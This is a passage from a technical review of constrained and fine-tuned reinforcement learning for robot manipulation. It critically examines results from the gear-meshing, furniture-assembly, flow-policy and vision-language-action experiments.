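To keep the multiplier from overshooting, as it did in the two-route cycle, Ding's team added a damping term, which they call momentum:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(C-d) + k_d\,(C - C_{\text{old}})\big),$$

where *C*_old is the cost at the previous update. Suppose the collision rate has fallen from 5 to 4 per cent, with a budget of 2 per cent, η = 200 and *k*_d = 500. The ordinary term adds 4 and the damping term subtracts 5, so the multiplier starts to fall while the cost is still too high but improving.

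Unless the multiplier hits zero, the damping terms from successive updates add up to *k*_d times the difference between the current cost and the first one. The damping term therefore acts like the proportional term in Stooke's PID controller, though Ding and colleagues describe it as a derivative term.

The quadratic term takes a different form in the paper's printed update rule for training, where it squares a clipped estimate of how much the new policy would raise the cost compared with the old one and omits the limit *d*. At the start of an update, the two policies are the same, so this estimate is zero. The term then penalises any predicted increase in cost, even far inside the limit, and does nothing to reduce a cost that is already too high. Ding's team also set β equal to the multiplier's learning rate, and they call the result a mild regulariser with "approximate exactness". If their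 code follows the printed rule, the multiplier and its damping probably do most to enforce the limit, and the theorem about large β has little bearing on the experiments.

### Fitting a gear onto a shaft

In the first stage of the task, the gripper moves the gear to the shaft and lines it up. In the second, it presses the gear down while turning it until the teeth mesh. The policy observes the position and motion of the fingertips, the forces and torques at the hand, and its own last action. It outputs a small shift and rotation of the target pose. An impedance controller converts the adjusted target into force, acting like a spring between the actual and target poses. During training, the critic also receives information that the real robot lacks, such as the exact poses of both parts.

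The reward favours alignment at several distance scales, with bonuses for engaging the gear and finishing, and penalties for large and abrupt actions. The cost is 1 at each step with a contact force above 15 N and 0 otherwise, and its average must stay below 0.002. To prepare the policy for the physical robot, the simulator moves the shaft by up to 5 cm in each direction, adds noise to the observed positions and varies the controller's gains.

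On the robot, Ding and colleagues report success rates over 20 trials. The other figures are averages over successful trials only.

| | PPO | PPO-EAL | PPO-EAL with damping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 30% | 80% | about 80% |
| Peak force (N) | 53.4 ± 8.4 | 28.7 ± 5.7 | 21.5 ± 4.8 |
| Peak torque (Nm) | 3.0 ± 0.7 | 3.0 ± 0.5 | 2.6 ± 0.3 |
| Completion time (s) | 9.1 ± 4.1 | 11.3 ± 6.1 | 9.3 ± 5.2 |

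With 20 trials per policy, a gap as large as 6 versus 16 successes would arise by chance less than once in 200 such comparisons if both policies were equally good. In another set of 20 trials, with the shaft outside the training area, PPO-EAL again succeeded about 80 per cent of the time and PPO never did. These results are evidence of a difference between the policies tested, but weaker evidence of one between the algorithms, because the paper does not report how many policies the team trained with each algorithm for this task.

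The force figures are weaker evidence. PPO's average covers about six runs and excludes its fourteen failures. A jammed gear may well produce the highest force, so the averages do not measure the risk to the parts across all attempts.

### Why the peaks exceeded 15 N

Even with damping, the average peak force was well above 15 N. This alone does not violate the constraint, which limits how often the force exceeds 15 N but not by how much, so a step at 16 N counts the same as a step at 53 N. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* acknowledges the same weakness in its own measure, the time spent over a limit.

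The paper gives no violation rate for the physical robot, but the peak forces allow a rough check. The average peak in successful PPO-EAL runs is more than two standard deviations above 15 N, so nearly every one of these runs must have exceeded the limit at some point. A run with one step over the limit needs at least 500 steps to stay within the allowed rate of 0.002. For a run of 11.3 seconds, that means at least 44 decisions per second. The paper does not report the decision rate, but at 15 per second, one such step would be 0.6 per cent of the run, three times the allowed rate. The hardware rate may therefore have been too high, though a force sensor can also register short peaks between decisions that the training cost would have missed.

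A mismatch in contact stiffness is a likely reason for higher forces on hardware. He and Deng (2026) measured its effect in simulation in *Constraint-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Variable Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Robotic Insertion*. They used PPO to train an arm to push a peg into a tilted hole, with force penalties in the reward and a limit between 6.5 and 9 N given to the policy as an input. A trial counts as a full success only if the force along the hole stays within the limit at every simulated step. Over five seeds, the arm inserted the peg in 96.5 per cent of trials but stayed within the limit in 85.8 per cent, with a standard deviation of 7.7 points between seeds. When the contact was 25 per cent stiffer than in training, full success fell to 32.5 per cent.

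He and Deng's measure would have suited the gear experiment because it counts the runs that finish the job without ever exceeding the limit, which is what an engineer with a fragile part wants to know. At the tightest limit of 6.5 N, the policy fully succeeded by this measure in only 36.9 per cent of runs, compared with 3.1 per cent for a policy that did not receive the limit as an input. Both policies still completed the insertions, so the ordinary success rate would not have shown the difference.

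### A fixed force penalty on a similar task

Ding's team describe a reward with no force penalty in the gear experiment, so plain PPO was not directly trained to limit force. The comparison therefore shows the effect of taking force into account during training, but not whether a constraint works better than a well-tuned penalty. The team also did not run a PPO-Lagrangian policy on the physical robot, so the hardware trials cannot separate the effect of the quadratic term from that of an ordinary multiplier.

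An earlier experiment supplies a penalty baseline on a similar task. Noseworthy, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *FORGE*, used PPO to train a Franka Panda arm in simulation for peg insertion, gear meshing and nut threading. For a contact force *F* and a threshold *F*_th, their penalty is

$$-b\,\max\big(0,\ \lVert F\rVert - F_{\text{th}}\big),$$

with *b* = 0.05 for the gear. Unlike the yes-or-no cost, it grows with the excess: in a single step, a force 1 N over the threshold costs 0.05 and one 40 N over costs 2. The threshold varied between 5 and 10 N during training, and the policy received it as an input so that an operator could change it later. Each row below covers 45 gear trials on the physical robot, spread over three trained policies.

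| Version | Controller gain | Success | Mean force (N) | Peak force (N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With force penalty | middle | 98% | 8.0 | 15.1 |
| Without force penalty | middle | 73% | 9.5 | 15.7 |
| Without force penalty | low | 82% | 6.5 | 11.0 |

At the same gain, the penalty raised the success rate by 25 percentage points and barely changed the peak force. The penalty probably helped partly because the parts slipped less in the gripper, which may also help explain the success rates in Ding's experiment. The average peak force was still above every threshold used in training, so penalizing the excess force did not prevent short violations either.

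Lowering the gain reduced the peak force more than the penalty did. A lower gain produces less force for the same error, whatever the policy has learned. The FORGE controllers could command at most 6.4 to 20 N, depending on their settings. We therefore can't tell which training method is gentler by comparing the forces of 15.1 N in one laboratory and 21.5 N in the other, especially since the gears and force measurements also differed. The FORGE results show that a fixed penalty can be a strong alternative, so the gear experiment should have included one.

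Noseworthy and colleagues also tested whether the policy stays within its force threshold when the task requires more force. A plastic buckle needed 15 N to snap shut. The robot started with a threshold of 7.5 N and raised it by 5 N after each attempt it judged a failure. In nine of ten trials, the buckle closed on the third attempt, with the threshold at 17.5 N, as expected. In the other trial, it closed on the second attempt, with the threshold at 12.5 N, so the policy must have pressed harder than allowed.

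### Five seeds and their average

The best evidence for PPO-EAL's reliability comes from a simulated ANYmal C. Ding and colleagues limited how often a joint could deviate by more than 0.5 rad, turn faster than 6 rad/s or exceed 75 Nm of torque. In the main comparison, PPO-EAL met all three limits with and without damping. PPO-Lagrangian also met them, with a final reward of 27.16, compared with 27.63 for PPO-EAL with damping.

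The team then trained PPO-EAL with five seeds. The table gives the damped version's violation rates at the end of training, converted to violations per 100,000 samples.

| Seed | Position (limit 1,000) | Speed (limit 100) | Torque (limit 5) | Verdict in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 870 | 76 | 1.0 | passed |
| 0 | 860 | 97 | 6.6 | failed |
| 1 | 1,100 | 70 | 1.7 | marginal |
| 2 | 950 | 120 | 6.5 | failed |
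| 199 | 810 | 75 | 1.0 | passed |
| Average | 910 | 88 | 3.4 | passed |

The average meets every limit, although three of the five policies exceed at least one. They exceed different limits, and for each limit the lower values from the other seeds bring the average under it. On torque, two policies are about 30 per cent over the limit, but three very low values bring the average down to 3.4. An engineer would install only one policy, and on these results it would have about a two in five chance of meeting every limit. Testing each policy in simulation and keeping one that passes would remove much of this risk, but would require more training runs.

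Without damping, seed 42 passed, seed 1 was marginal and the other three seeds failed. The main comparison uses seed 42, the default, so it makes the undamped algorithm look more reliable than it is. Damping seems to help, since it lowered the average torque rate from 7.7 to 3.4, but one more pass among five seeds is weak evidence for a higher pass rate.

It is also hard to measure whether a policy meets the torque limit. A batch of 100,000 samples from a policy exactly at the limit would contain five violations on average, and often three or seven by chance. Averages over the last 100 updates are less noisy, and by that measure the same three seeds of the damped version exceed a limit.

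The paper counts the policy as safe with the penalty factor β at 1, 10 and 20 times its default, and as unsafe at 50 and 100 times, in line with the final values. But averaged over the last 100 updates, the policies at 10 and 20 times the default also exceeded a limit, with 6.8 torque violations per 100,000 samples at 10 times and 1,200 position violations at 20 times. Ding and colleagues suggest that a large quadratic term amplifies estimation errors. That is plausible, but the table appears to show one run per factor, and changing only the seed moved the results by similar amounts.

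Finally, the team varied the limits, testing six combinations. The damped version passed with three, was marginal with one and failed with two, both of which had the strictest torque limit of one violation per 100,000. The undamped version passed only with the default limits. It failed when the team doubled the torque allowance and changed nothing else, as the position rate rose to 1,400 against a limit of 1,000. Relaxing a limit cannot rule out a policy that was already acceptable, so an acceptable policy still existed, but training did not find it.

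### Other limits tested on hardware

Few experiments have checked such limits on physical robots. *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* notes that researchers have largely tested methods such as CPO and IPO on simulated benchmarks, and calls constrained training for humanoid hardware an open challenge. *ECO*, which limits energy use, compares the knee torque of a physical humanoid under different training methods. Kim's measurements on Raibo are still more informative about the constraint than the gear trials, because they give the rate at which the physical robot exceeded its torque limit, which is the quantity that training restricted.

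*Learning Hybrid-Control Policies for High-Precision In-Contact Manipulation Under Uncertainty* (2026) tests peg insertion on a Franka FR3, where a force above 20 N counts as breaking the peg. In 100 trials, the measured force passed this limit once, under a policy that controls only position. Average force was up to about 30 per cent lower with a policy that can also control force directly than with one that adjusts its stiffness, and the two had similar success. But the robot estimated force from its joint torques and smoothed the result, so it could miss brief spikes. If each new reading counts for 8 per cent of the smoothed value, as the published setting suggests, a one-millisecond spike would have to exceed the resting force by 250 N to register as a 20 N increase. Peak forces from different laboratories are therefore hard to compare unless the laboratories use the same filter.

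A check at run time can prevent some violations that training does not. *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) places an optimiser between a learned policy and the motors to adjust the policy's commands so that they respect the robot's limits. Without the optimiser, the policy caused 3.14 torque violations per second in simulation and 10.04 violations per second on the physical robot, mostly of torque limits. Adding it eliminated the violations in simulation and left only joint-speed violations on hardware. Ding's team plan to add a similar safety filter to PPO-EAL. A filter for contact force would be harder to build because the force depends on the stiffness and exact position of the parts, which the robot does not know in advance.

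## Fine-tuning a furniture-assembly policy with PPO

The arms that fitted gears learned from scratch, but assembling furniture takes several stages, and a robot that starts with random movements would almost never finish one. In *Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization*, Ren, Lidard and colleagues (2024) therefore first trained a diffusion policy to imitate 50 human demonstrations and then improved it with PPO, although other researchers had expected policy gradients to work poorly on diffusion policies. With this method, DPPO, a physical robot succeeded in 16 of 20 attempts. The reward did not penalize rough or jerky motion.

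### Why PPO cannot use the action's probability

A diffusion policy starts with a random sample $a^K$ and removes noise from it in *K* steps. At each step, a neural network estimates the remaining noise, and the policy samples a slightly cleaner version:

$$a^{k-1}\sim\mathcal{N}\big(\mu_\theta(a^k,k,s),\ \sigma_k^2\big).$$

The robot carries out only the last version, $a^0$. Behaviour cloning trains the network to predict noise added to demonstrated actions. The resulting policy can represent several ways of doing a task. If half the demonstrators pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a single Gaussian fitted to both groups is centred on the obstacle, while a diffusion policy can choose either side.

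PPO needs the ratio of the new to the old probability of the action that the robot took. Many denoising paths can end in the same action, so its probability is an integral over all of them:

$$\pi_\theta(a^0\mid s)=\int \pi_\theta(a^0,a^1,\dots,a^K\mid s)\,da^1\cdots da^K .$$

In the furniture task, the policy outputs eight actions at a time, each made up of ten numbers, and uses five denoising steps, so the integral has 400 dimensions. Ren and colleagues also tried using a numerical estimate of the probability in the policy gradient. On a simulated task in which an arm puts a drinks can into a bin, the success rate fell to zero.

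### Each denoising step as a decision

DPPO avoids the integral by treating each denoising step as a separate decision. The state for that decision is the robot's state and the current noisy action, $(s_t,a_t^k)$, and the choice is the next, less noisy version, $a_t^{k-1}$. All steps but the last earn zero reward and leave the robot's state unchanged. The last step sends $a_t^0$ to the robot, which executes it and receives the ordinary reward. A new random sample then starts the next chain. Ren and colleagues call this a two-layer decision process, with the denoising chain nested inside the robot's sequence of decisions.

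Each small decision has a Gaussian probability, so PPO can compute its ratio as easily as for a joint target. The policy gradient keeps its usual form, with one term for each denoising step:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t^{k-1}\mid a_t^k,s_t)\,A_t\Big].$$

If the robot inserts the leg and the advantage is positive, the update makes each denoising step that produced the action more likely. PPO uses the probabilities of these individual steps, so it doesn't need the total probability of the final action.

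A furniture episode lasts 700 time steps, which is about 88 decisions when the policy plans eight steps at a time. Counting each of the five denoising steps per plan as a separate decision raises the total to about 440, so PPO has to distribute the credit for a successful assembly over a longer chain.

### The settings that made it work

Diffusion policies often use 20 or even 100 denoising steps, and training all of them is slow. In many of their experiments, Ren and colleagues kept the original network frozen for the first ten of 20 steps and trained a copy for the last ten. Training only three steps could slow learning and lower the final success rate. For furniture assembly, they used a faster sampler that replaces the 100 steps with five, and trained all five.

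They also gave the noisier steps less influence by multiplying the advantage by a discount factor once for each step remaining before the final action. With the furniture setting of 0.9, the last of the five steps has a weight of 1 and the first has a weight of 0.9⁴, or about 0.66.

The noise needed a lower limit. In the usual schedule, σ falls to around 0.0001 by the last step, which leaves almost no exploration. Ren and colleagues kept it at 0.04 or more for furniture and at 0.1 for most other tasks. When they allowed less noise on a task that involved placing a square nut on a rod, training collapsed. When computing probabilities, they used a σ of at least 0.1 even when the actual noise was smaller. Without this second limit, the gradient could become very large. For a sample one standard deviation from the mean, the derivative of the log-probability is 10 at σ = 0.1 and 10,000 at σ =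 0.0001.

The critic receives the robot's state but not the partly denoised action, so all the denoising steps in a chain share one baseline. Critics that also received the action did better on a simple hopping robot but worse on harder tasks, probably because the value of a long, noisy action is hard to predict. In the furniture experiments, Ren and colleagues clipped PPO's ratio to within 0.001 of 1, instead of the usual 0.2. They chose the clipping range for each task so that PPO would clip about 10 to 20 per cent of the samples in a batch.

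### One table leg, three policies

In the main hardware test, a Franka Panda arm pushes a tabletop into the corner of a fixture, picks up a leg, inserts it and screws it in. People recorded the 50 demonstrations in simulation with a 3D mouse. Fine-tuning then ran in 1,000 parallel simulations, with a reward only for completing a stage of the task.

On the physical robot, four cameras tracked printed tags on the parts. The simulator had added similar measurement noise to the policy's observations. The team did no further training on the robot. They ran 20 trials per policy, and the experimenter did not know which policy was running.

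DPPO assembled the leg in 80 per cent of the trials. A Gaussian policy, trained on the same demonstrations and fine-tuned with ordinary PPO, succeeded 88 per cent of the time in simulation but never on the robot, where its motion was volatile and jittery. Ren and colleagues then repeated the Gaussian fine-tuning with an added imitation loss, which keeps the policy close to the cloned one. This version succeeded 53 per cent of the time in simulation and 50 per cent on the robot.

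Twenty trials are enough to show that the plain Gaussian policy failed. It is less certain that DPPO is better than the version with the imitation loss. If those two policies were equally good, a gap as large as 16 successes to 10 would still arise by chance in about one in ten such comparisons.

The training also differed in a way that favoured DPPO. To prepare DPPO for hardware, Ren and colleagues added random noise to its actions in simulation, imitating an imperfect motor controller. The same noise reduced the Gaussian policy's success to zero, so that policy was trained without it. Tolerating the noise is an advantage of DPPO, but the comparison can't separate the effect of training with noise from the effect of the diffusion policy itself.

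In simulation, the team tested three furniture tasks, each with two levels of variation in the starting positions. DPPO improved the cloned policy in all six settings. The Gaussian policy fell to a zero success rate in four of them, except in one training run. It did slightly better than DPPO at assembling a lamp when the starting positions varied little, possibly because that task needs bolder exploration.

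### Where the smoother motion came from

DPPO had no penalty for force, speed or jerk, and it rewarded gentle and violent insertions equally, so the smoother motion must have come from something other than a safety objective. The two Gaussian policies are the best evidence that it came from staying near the demonstrations. Both had the same task reward, but the one without an imitation loss worked only in the simulator. Adding that loss alone raised success on the robot from zero to 50 per cent.

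DPPO had no imitation loss. Ren and colleagues argue that the denoising process has an effect similar to that of an imitation loss, because each step adds noise and also moves the action back towards those in the demonstrations. In their example, a simulated arm has to get past several obstacles. DPPO's exploratory paths spread out around the demonstrated routes, and became less orderly when the researchers added noise only at the last denoising step. A Gaussian policy adds separate noise to each of the 80 numbers in a furniture plan, so consecutive targets scatter independently.

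This is weak protection. The policy can inherit excessive force from the demonstrations, which people recorded using a mouse that doesn't let them feel contact. PPO can also move the policy away from the demonstrated motion whenever a rougher one completes more stages. The hardware trials counted successful assemblies but did not measure contact forces, so a robot could have finished 16 table legs and still pressed harder on each than the 15 N limit in the gear experiment.

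### What it costs to stay near the demonstrations

Designers can hold a policy near its starting point more deliberately. If π₀ is the frozen cloned policy, an imitation loss of the kind Ren and colleagues describe adds a bonus to PPO's objective for actions that π₀ considers likely, while a KL penalty subtracts the divergence from π₀:

$$\text{imitation bonus}=\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\log\pi_0(a\mid s)\big],$$

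$$\text{KL penalty}=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)-\log\pi_0(a\mid s)\big].$$

The imitation bonus and the KL penalty both include the log π₀ term, but the KL penalty also discourages the policy from becoming too predictable. A policy can maximize the imitation bonus by always choosing the clone's most likely action, but its KL penalty is zero only if it reproduces the clone's whole distribution, including the variety in the demonstrations.

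For two Gaussians with the same standard deviation σ and means that differ by δ, the KL divergence is δ²/(2σ²). Suppose the clone places a table leg 4 mm to one side of the hole, with a σ of 2 mm, and every millimetre closer raises the success rate by 10 percentage points. Up to 4 mm, fine-tuning maximises

$$0.1\,\delta-\beta\,\frac{\delta^2}{2\cdot 2^2},$$

which is highest at δ = 0.4/β. With β = 0.1, the policy moves the full 4 mm. With β = 0.2, it moves only 2 mm and gives up half of the possible improvement.

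In a direction that has no effect on the reward, the best shift is zero at any positive β, so even a small penalty should discourage pointless changes, such as jitter that neither helps nor hurts in the simulator. The penalty is stricter where the demonstrators were more consistent. If σ were 1 mm in the example, the policy would move only 1 mm at β = 0.1. The strictness is useful if they were consistent because the task required precision, but harmful if they all made the same mistake.

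In the furniture experiment, the imitation loss lowered simulated success by 35 percentage points. Some of the lost successes may have depended on movements that only the simulator allowed, so the reduction in usable success was probably smaller. Still, an engineer who tuned α for the highest simulated success would have chosen zero over the tested value of 0.1, and that policy would have failed on the robot.

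### Backpropagation through the denoising steps

In *Fine-tuning Diffusion Policies with Backpropagation Through Diffusion Timesteps*, Yang, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained randomly initialised policies on two simulated walking and running tasks. DPPO learned more slowly than ordinary PPO with a Gaussian policy and reached a lower final performance. They suspect that DPPO's longer decision chain makes it harder to work out which decision deserves the credit. Ren and colleagues had also found that Gaussian policies trained faster from scratch, and they recommend DPPO mainly for fine-tuning.

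The alternative, NCDPO, draws all the random numbers for a denoising chain in advance and treats them as part of the state, which makes the chain a deterministic function of the state and those numbers. It then adds a little Gaussian noise to the chain's output, so the executed action has a simple probability, conditional on the random numbers. PPO can use that probability directly, and the gradient passes back through every denoising step to the network's parameters.

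NCDPO outperformed DPPO on simulated locomotion and did about as well on manipulation. It computes gradients through the whole denoising chain, which takes more computation and can make the gradients vanish or explode. The results so far give little reason to prefer NCDPO over DPPO for an assembly policy that already has good demonstrations.

### Policy gradients for flow policies

Many newer robot policies use flow matching instead of diffusion. A flow policy also turns random noise into an action over several steps, but its network predicts a velocity that carries the sample towards the action. The path is deterministic once the starting noise is fixed, so the intermediate steps have no Gaussian probabilities that DPPO could use.

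In *ReinFlow*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) restore the randomness with a second network that learns how much noise to add at each step. The noise makes every step Gaussian again, and PPO trains both networks together. They discard the noise network after fine-tuning, which makes the policy deterministic again for deployment (*A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). ReinFlow worked with a single denoising step on two manipulation tasks, and across all the tasks it needed 63 per cent less training time than DPPO. All the tests were in simulation.

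The ReinFlow experiments also measured how much staying near a starting policy limits reward. On a simulated humanoid, Zhang's team penalised the squared distance between the new and original policies' actions from the same starting noise. This penalty is convenient for flow policies because it needs no probabilities. A strong penalty kept the humanoid close to its original performance. As they weakened it, the reward rose towards the level they reached when they used a bonus for randomness instead. They concluded that such a penalty is generally unnecessary, but they based this on simulated reward, and the furniture experiment shows why it may not hold on a physical robot.

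*Flow Matching Policy Gradients* (2025) takes another approach, Flow Policy Optimization (FPO), which needs no probabilities at all. To train a flow policy by imitation, the program mixes an action with random noise and measures the squared error in the network's predicted velocity. FPO computes this error for an action that the robot has already taken, under both the old and the new network, and uses

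$$\hat w=\exp\big(\text{loss}_{\text{old}}-\text{loss}_{\text{new}}\big)$$

in place of PPO's ratio. If the loss falls by 0.05, the ratio rises to 1.05. A network with a smaller error on an action usually produces that action more often, so raising the ratio for actions with positive advantages improves the policy. The match is not exact. *ReFPO* (2026) explains that the loss estimates a bound on the log-probability, so clipping restrains changes in the bound and only indirectly changes in behaviour.

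*Flow Policy Gradients for Robot Control* (Yi, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original FPO was unstable on simulated walking robots, even after the team tried many settings. Their version, FPO++, computes and clips a separate ratio for each noise sample, and limits how quickly training can make a bad action less likely. With these changes, policies trained from scratch transferred to two physical humanoids. In simulated manipulation, FPO++ fine-tuned cloned policies faster than two versions of DPPO, which often failed when the cloned policy rarely succeeded, as in one task where its initial success rate was about 10 per cent. The team had adapted both versions of DPPO to flow policies themselves, so the result is weaker evidence against the original method.

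The limit on bad actions hurt performance when Yi and colleagues trained an arm from random initial weights to lift a cube, using a sparse reward. The arm's success rate was 7 per cent with the limit and 73 per cent with ordinary PPO clipping. They suggest that the limit kept the policy too close to its random starting point, and they switched it off for fine-tuning.

### Corrections on top of a frozen policy

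A residual policy leaves the cloned policy unchanged and adds a learned correction to its output:

$$a = a_{\text{base}} + a_{\text{residual}}.$$

PPO trains only the correction, which can be an ordinary Gaussian policy that takes the base action as an input, so PPO doesn't need the base policy's unknown probabilities. Ren and colleagues describe a 2024 version by Ankile and colleagues, in which a diffusion policy plans several actions ahead and a residual policy trained with on-policy reinforcement learning corrects them one at a time. At ten steps per second, a policy that corrects every step can respond to a slipping part within a tenth of a second, while one that commits to eight actions may take 0.8 seconds. Ren's team, which included Ankile, adds that the residual policy lacks DPPO's tendency to explore near the demonstrations.

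A residual policy can put a hard limit on how far fine-tuning moves each target, which a KL penalty cannot do. If the designer clamps the correction to 5 mm, no target can be more than 5 mm from the one the base policy chose, however much reward a larger change would earn. But the limit applies to each target separately, so many small corrections in the same direction can still bring the robot into a position that no demonstrator visited, where the base policy may behave badly. The clamp also does not limit force, since a stiff arm can press hard even if its target moves only 5 mm.

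### Adding collision penalties to DPPO

DPPO can also train on a reward with explicit penalties. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used it in *MoDex* to teach a robot hand to pick up three objects one after another without dropping those it already held. An automatic program supplied the demonstrations. The fine-tuning reward included penalties for hitting or nearly hitting the table and for moving fingers that the grasp did not need. Lu and colleagues explain that idle fingers otherwise start to twitch when the reward is sparse. Starting from demonstrations therefore does not always prevent unnecessary movement in a diffusion policy.

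| Stage | Simulation: cloned | Simulation: fine-tuned | Hardware: cloned | Hardware: fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First object | 57% | 75% | 40% | 58% |
| Second object | 50% | 50% | 20% | 27% |
| Third object | 42% | 45% | 7% | 20% |

PPO trained from scratch on the same reward never picked up an object in the tests. In simulation, fine-tuning clearly helped with the first object but not with the second. On hardware, the fine-tuned policy did better at every stage. The percentages are consistent with 45 attempts per policy, which would mean nine successes compared with three for the third object.

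The collision penalty has two gaps. It applies only until the hand has lifted the new object while still holding the earlier ones, so hitting the table after that is not penalized. Lu and colleagues also clip the total reward before success to a fixed range, so once the total reaches the lower limit, a worse collision adds no further penalty. They tested removing two of the other reward terms, but not the collision penalty, and they report success rates rather than collisions. The higher success rate on hardware is therefore not evidence that the hand hit the table less often.

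## Fine-tuning vision-language-action models for task success

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the spoon on the towel", and outputs robot movements. One model can therefore attempt many tasks, whereas the furniture policy could do only one. Engineers start from a model pretrained on images and text, train it on demonstrations from many robots, and then usually apply supervised fine-tuning, which is behaviour cloning on the target tasks. Reinforcement learning can follow as a last stage. Its reward is often a single point for finishing the task, with no term for force, speed or collisions.

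### How a VLA chooses a movement

OpenVLA, an open-source model built on a 7-billion-parameter language model, generates movements the way it generates text. Each action consists of seven numbers that specify the change in the gripper's position, the change in its orientation, and whether it opens or closes. OpenVLA divides the range of each number into 256 bins and gives every bin its own token, a unit of the model's vocabulary (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025, *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*). For each number, the model outputs a probability for every bin, and the program samples one.

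PPO is easy to apply to this design because the probability of the whole action is the product of seven token probabilities. If an update makes each token 3 per cent more likely, the probability ratio for the action is 1.03⁷, or about 1.23, which is outside the usual clipping range.

The bins also limit how far the robot can move in one step. They cover only the 1st to 99th percentile of the training data, so fine-tuning cannot produce a larger step, even if it would earn more reward. The limit applies to commanded movement, not to force.

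Physical Intelligence's π₀ and π₀.₅ models use flow matching instead. A vision-language model processes the images and the instruction, and a smaller network, the action expert, turns random noise into a sequence of movements. PPO therefore lacks the action probability it needs, as described for flow policies in the previous section. *πRL* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) offers two solutions. Flow-Noise learns how much noise to add at each denoising step, as ReinFlow does, and computes PPO's ratio from the probability of the entire denoising chain. Flow-SDE adds noise on a fixed schedule and corrects the velocity so that, in theory, the distribution of final actions stays the same. It uses DPPO's two-layer decision process but adds noise at only one randomly chosen denoising step per plan, which shortens the chain of decisions and made training about twice as fast.

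*The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that PPO trains the action expert only at the denoising steps used in the rollouts, whereas imitation learning trains it at every point between noise and action. Changing the number of denoising steps after fine-tuning may therefore lose some of the improvement.

### GRPO and a group of eight rollouts

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which comes from language-model training, keeps PPO's clipping but has no critic. The program runs the policy several times from the same starting situation and compares the results. If rollout *i* earns a total reward *R*ᵢ, its advantage is

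$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)},$$

with the mean and standard deviation taken over the group. Suppose that two of eight rollouts succeed and earn 1, and the other six earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each success has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73 and each failure has −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero. Other outcomes give these values:

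| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Rare successes and rare failures both have a large effect on the policy. When all eight rollouts in a group end the same way, the group provides no gradient.

In this form of GRPO, every action in a rollout gets the same advantage. If the robot grasps a bottle well and then drops it, the good grasp gets the same −0.58 as the drop. An accurate critic could separate the two. If it predicts a success rate of 0.25 at the start and 0.60 once the robot holds the bottle, the grasp has an advantage of about +0.35 and the drop has a negative one. GRPO can still learn to grasp, because successful rollouts also contain good grasps, but it needs more rollouts to average out the noise.

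### PPO compared with imitation

Liu and colleagues compared these methods on OpenVLA with a simulated WidowX arm that had to put a named object on a plate. The reward was 0.1 for grasping and holding the correct object and 1 for placing it. Training used 16 objects, 16 table surfaces and varied positions.

Liu and colleagues tested PPO, GRPO and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which uses recorded pairs of attempts to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. PPO did best. They suggest that GRPO's advantage estimates become unstable because each movement changes the scene for the next. They also suggest that DPO had trouble because the sparse reward barely distinguished between attempts, and because the recorded attempts differed from what the robot encountered when acting on its own. They used only two random seeds per method, and GRPO has since worked well on other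 robot tasks, so the result does not establish which algorithm is better for VLAs in general.

Several choices reduced the time and memory PPO needed. The critic was a small network attached to OpenVLA. A critic with its own copy of the large model gave about the same reward but trained 35 per cent more slowly and needed 81 GB of memory instead of 44. PPO made a single pass over each batch, since more passes took longer without improving the result. Starting with 140 demonstrations roughly halved the number of simulated steps needed. Training took about 42 hours on one graphics card.

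The comparison model is OpenVLA trained by imitation on demonstrations from a motion planner. Training sets ranged up to 64,000 demonstrations, but performance stopped improving at about 16,000, so the comparison uses that version. The table gives success rates over three seeds in the training setting and in some of the tests with unfamiliar conditions.

| Test | Imitation | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Training setting | 78.1% | 93.8% |
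| **Vision** | | |
| New table surface | 71.9% | 84.4% |
| Strong image noise | 50.5% | 66.7% |
| **Language and objects** | | |
| New objects | 45.3% | 71.4% |
| New wording of the instruction | 67.2% | 89.1% |
| Choice between two new objects | 29.7% | 57.8% |
| **Movement** | | |
| New object and plate positions | 56.8% | 80.7% |
| New starting pose of the arm | 33.9% | 79.7% |
| Object moved during the attempt | 28.6% | 74.5% |

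PPO had the higher success rate in every row, but part of its lead came from doing better in the training setting. A new table surface reduced success by 8 per cent of its original value for imitation and by 10 per cent for PPO, so PPO was no more robust to that change. When the object moved during the attempt, success fell by 63 per cent of its original value for imitation and by 21 per cent for PPO.

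Much of this difference probably arises because the planner's demonstrations never showed a robot recovering from a mistake. After an error, the imitation policy continued towards the wrong place. The PPO policy failed at some attempts during training, which gave it practice at trying again. More demonstrations of the same kind would not have supplied that practice, but demonstrations with recoveries might have narrowed the gap. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites the study as evidence that PPO generalises better than imitation but needs far more resources to train.

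PPO's training movements also covered more of the workspace and a wider range of gripper angles. This variety probably helped with new starting poses, but a real arm that uses more of the workspace has more chances to hit something. The tests, all in simulation, measured grasping and placing but did not count collisions.

### Success as the only reward

In *SimpleVLA-RL*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2025) removed even the small reward for grasping, so a rollout earned 1 if it completed the task and 0 otherwise. They trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT, a faster successor to OpenVLA, using GRPO with eight rollouts per scene. They discarded groups whose rollouts all succeeded or all failed, and sampled new ones until the batch contained only mixed groups.

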